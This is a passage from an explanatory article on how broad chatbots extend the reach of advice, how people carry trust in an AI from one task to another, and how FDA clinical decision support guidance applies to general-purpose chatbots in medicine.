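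Penda's tool had no such ceiling because the model checked every visit. Korom and colleagues report more than 8,000 checks a day in a chain that sees just over 1,000 patients a day. After the coaching began, about 20 fewer visits in 100 ended with a serious warning unresolved. Most checks found nothing serious, so it might be fairer to count only the 45 to 50 visits in 100 that would have started with a serious warning. The drop is then 40% to 44% of the visits counted instead of 20%, but it is still about 20 in every 100 visits overall.

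One visit may include several orders, so these results do not show that Penda's tool had 20 times the influence of a drug alert. But if alerts change 1% of orders, a visit would have to include about 20 orders for alerts to change as many decisions per visit as Penda's tool did. The alert figures also include orders that doctors would have corrected anyway, while Penda's figure comes from a comparison with clinicians who saw no warnings.

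The tool was just as broad before the repairs and coaching, when it made hardly any difference, so breadth alone did not produce this result.

When clinicians have to request advice, a tool's reach also depends on how often they do so. With Penda's earlier button, clinicians asked for advice in 47% of visits after eight months, and they changed something after about 37% of the replies that Agweyu and colleagues reviewed. Multiplying these rates gives a loose estimate of changes in roughly 17% of visits. It is loose because the review covered only visits in which clinicians had requested the longest kind of reply, and they might have made some of the changes without it.

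A narrow tool can cover every case within its subject. Forecasting software produces a figure for every product, and Zalando's algorithm sets a price for each one. But neither can advise a manager on a difficult employee or a new lease. Consultants can, but they are too expensive to ask about most small decisions. Chatbots therefore extend the reach of advice most on the many minor questions that nobody would have built software or paid a consultant to answer.

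### Trust carried from one task to another

Breadth could also give a chatbot's advice more weight if people who find the chatbot good at one task trust it more on the next, as the added-weight view assumes. That trust may be misplaced, because a general chatbot can be reliable on some questions and unreliable on others that look similar.

People seem to expect an AI that is good at one task to be good at others. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), participants expected an AI's abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence to the contrary.

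Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, measured how much trust people carry over from one task to another. In random order, 240 American adults did three tasks with what appeared to be a single AI assistant. The assistant was simulated, with its accuracy fixed at 30% for spotting grammatical errors, 60% for planning a day's travel and 90% for answering questions about pictures. Each task had ten questions. Participants either answered each question themselves or let the AI answer, then saw the correct answer and estimated how likely the AI was to get the next one right.

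Participants whose estimate of the AI's accuracy was 10 points higher at the end of one task started the next with an estimate 3 to 4 points higher. At that rate, someone who finishes a writing task thinking a chatbot is right 90% of the time, rather than 60%, would expect it to be 9 to 12 points more accurate when starting a tax question. Participants who thought the AI was more accurate also let it answer more often.

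Some of the link between people's beliefs about the AI in different tasks may come from personality. People who generally trusted automation started every task with higher expectations, which would make their beliefs similar across tasks even if nothing carried over. But the AI's accuracy in one task also predicted expectations in the next, apparently through the impression it had left. Since the order of tasks was random, this is better evidence that beliefs carried over from one task to the next.

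Carry-over between tasks can also reduce a chatbot's influence. A participant who had just watched the assistant fail at grammar would start the picture questions with too little trust in it. Breadth therefore increases a chatbot's influence only if people's earlier experiences with it were good.

Within each task, participants also adjusted their beliefs only about half as much as they should have, given the answers they had seen.

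Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, found a similarly muted response to errors. They showed 577 American adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram, of which one, three or five failed. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success. If the tool succeeds 90% of the time, that chance is worth 45 cents, and at 50% it is worth 25. Average bids fell much less, from 27 cents among those who had seen one error to 21 cents among those who had seen five. (Participants had to write their own instructions to the tool, so some may have expected less success than they had watched.)

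Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, found that people lower their estimates of an AI's accuracy more after it fails at something people find easy. In the diagram experiment, errors on easy diagrams lowered participants' general expectations of AI more than errors on hard ones did, but they did not reduce bids significantly more. People may therefore change their opinion of a tool without using it much less.

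### When a better model gives worse answers

Seeing a language model answer one question only sometimes changes how well people expect it to answer another. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) asked people how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, showed them its answer to a different question, and let them revise their estimate. Most randomly chosen pairs of questions led to no change. The researchers then focused on pairs that were more likely to change beliefs and collected 18,972 examples. Wrong answers tended to change beliefs more than right ones.

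When people do generalize, a more capable model can mislead them more. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with two imaginary models. The first can answer only arithmetic questions. The second can also do multivariable calculus, but it fails at single-variable calculus, which is simpler. Users of the first model learn its limits and ask it 100 arithmetic questions, all of which it gets right. Users of the second conclude that it is good at mathematics and ask it 100 questions of each of the three kinds. It gets the single-variable questions wrong, so a third of its answers are wrong, even though it is at least as good as the first model on every question.

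The team checked eight real models for this problem. Of the eight, GPT-4 matched users' expectations best if they relied on a model whenever they thought it was more likely than not to be right, but worst if they required 99% confidence, as someone might for medical advice. The differences at the 99% level were tiny, and the researchers used a statistical model to predict what people would believe instead of watching them choose. All eight models are old, and newer ones may fail in different places.

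University students in *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?* (2025) trusted ChatGPT significantly more for summarizing than for finding sources or for entertainment. Those who trusted it more on demanding or factual tasks also tended to trust it more overall. This fits Biswas and colleagues' experiment, where about a third of a difference in trust carried over when the task changed.

None of these experiments tested whether doctors or managers carry trust from one kind of work to another. The closest is *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, in which participants, mostly nurses, accepted or rejected a language model's recommendations for 21 fictional patients in a row and rated their trust each time. That design can show how one recommendation affects trust in the next, but all 21 cases involve the same kind of work.

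Professionals may carry over less trust from other tasks when a chatbot advises them in their own field. In Biswas and colleagues' experiment, people who were more confident in their own ability let the AI answer less often than less confident people who believed it was equally accurate. A cardiologist would probably check a chatbot's advice on heart drugs however well it had written letters, but might be less careful with its advice on a rare skin disease.

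### Testing a tool that has no single purpose

Breadth also makes a tool harder to test. To be 95% confident that a tool errs in fewer than 1% of cases of one kind, a hospital needs about 300 cases in a row without an error. For a chatbot that doctors use for 500 kinds of question, the hospital would need about 150,000 cases to be as confident about each kind, and it would have to repeat the tests when the developer changed the model.

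In the United States, whether anyone must test the software before doctors use it depends partly on whether it counts as a medical device. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates such devices, explains how it makes that decision in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), nonbinding guidance issued in January. A 2016 law exempts decision support software that meets four conditions.

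The table applies the conditions to a drug-interaction alert and a general chatbot. The FDA lists the alert as an example of exempt software if it meets the last condition. The chatbot column is an interpretation. The Wireless-Life Sciences Alliance's *FDA CDS Guidance* (2026) points out that the FDA avoids language about particular kinds of model and applies the same test to rule-based software and generative AI.

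| Condition for exemption | Drug-interaction alert | General chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| It does not analyse medical images or signals such as ECG traces | Meets it | Meets it for typed questions, fails if it interprets a scan |
| It works from medical information, such as patient records and clinical guidelines | Meets it | Depends on whether its sources are reliable and accepted |
| It supports a health professional's judgment without replacing it | Meets it | Can meet it for a doctor, fails when a patient asks |
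| The professional can independently review the basis of the recommendation | Meets it if the doctor can see the rule and its source | Doubtful |

The same chatbot can therefore meet a condition for one question but not for the next. Carey reports in *LLMs in radiology may find opening in updated FDA guidance* that the new guidance could lead to wider use of language models in radiology. In one of its examples, the FDA says it does not intend to enforce device rules on software that turns a radiologist's written findings into a draft report with a suggested diagnosis. Software that analyzes the image itself remains a device.

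Independent review is the hardest condition for a chatbot to meet. The FDA wants doctors to be able to rely mainly on their own judgment, so it recommends that developers state the software's purpose and intended patients, the information it needs, how they built it and how well it performed in clinical studies. It also recommends that the output point out missing or unusual facts about the patient. In one of the FDA's examples, a program trained on 100,000 cases suggests follow-up after a mammogram. It fails the condition because doctors can't see which patient facts it used, what most influenced the recommendation, or enough about the cases to judge whether their own patients are similar.

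A chatbot that quotes a clinical guideline and links to it gives the doctor something to check. A fluent explanation is not enough for that, because the reasons a language model writes may not be what produced its answer. The developer of a general chatbot also has no particular group of patients on whom to validate it. The law firm McDermott, in *FDA loosens the reins*, advises companies that build decision support on language models to consider whether training data is accessible enough for doctors to complete a review.

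Software for urgent decisions fails the condition however clearly it shows the basis for its advice, because the doctor is unlikely to have time to review it. The FDA cites automation bias as a reason, since people rely more on software when they can't consider other information. A sepsis alarm is therefore a device. But *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026), by the law firm Covington, notes that the FDA still has not explained when a decision counts as time-critical. Chatbot developers face a further problem, because a doctor can ask the same question about a patient who is collapsing or one who is coming in next month.

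A general chatbot that fails the conditions is not automatically a device, because the legal definition depends on the software's intended use. The FDA says, for instance, that an activity monitor is not a medical device if nobody intends or markets it for a medical purpose. By the same reasoning, a company that sells a chatbot for general use might avoid device rules even though doctors ask it about patients. A specialized program that answered the same questions could need FDA approval. Breadth may thus let a chatbot influence medical decisions that nobody has tested it for, and leave the doctor responsible for noticing its errors.

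Many doctors worry about over-reliance. In *The "DeepSeek effect" and the adoption–integration gap of generative artificial intelligence*, a survey of critical-care physicians in China, 86.3% of 372 respondents counted it among their main ethical and safety concerns. The figure was almost the same, 86.4%, before the Chinese company DeepSeek's models became widely known.

Doctors also may not review advice even when they can. The FDA accepts ranked lists of options as a form of support that leaves the decision to the doctor, but GPT-4's wrong diagnoses misled radiologists in a study by Spitzer and colleagues most often when presented in that format.
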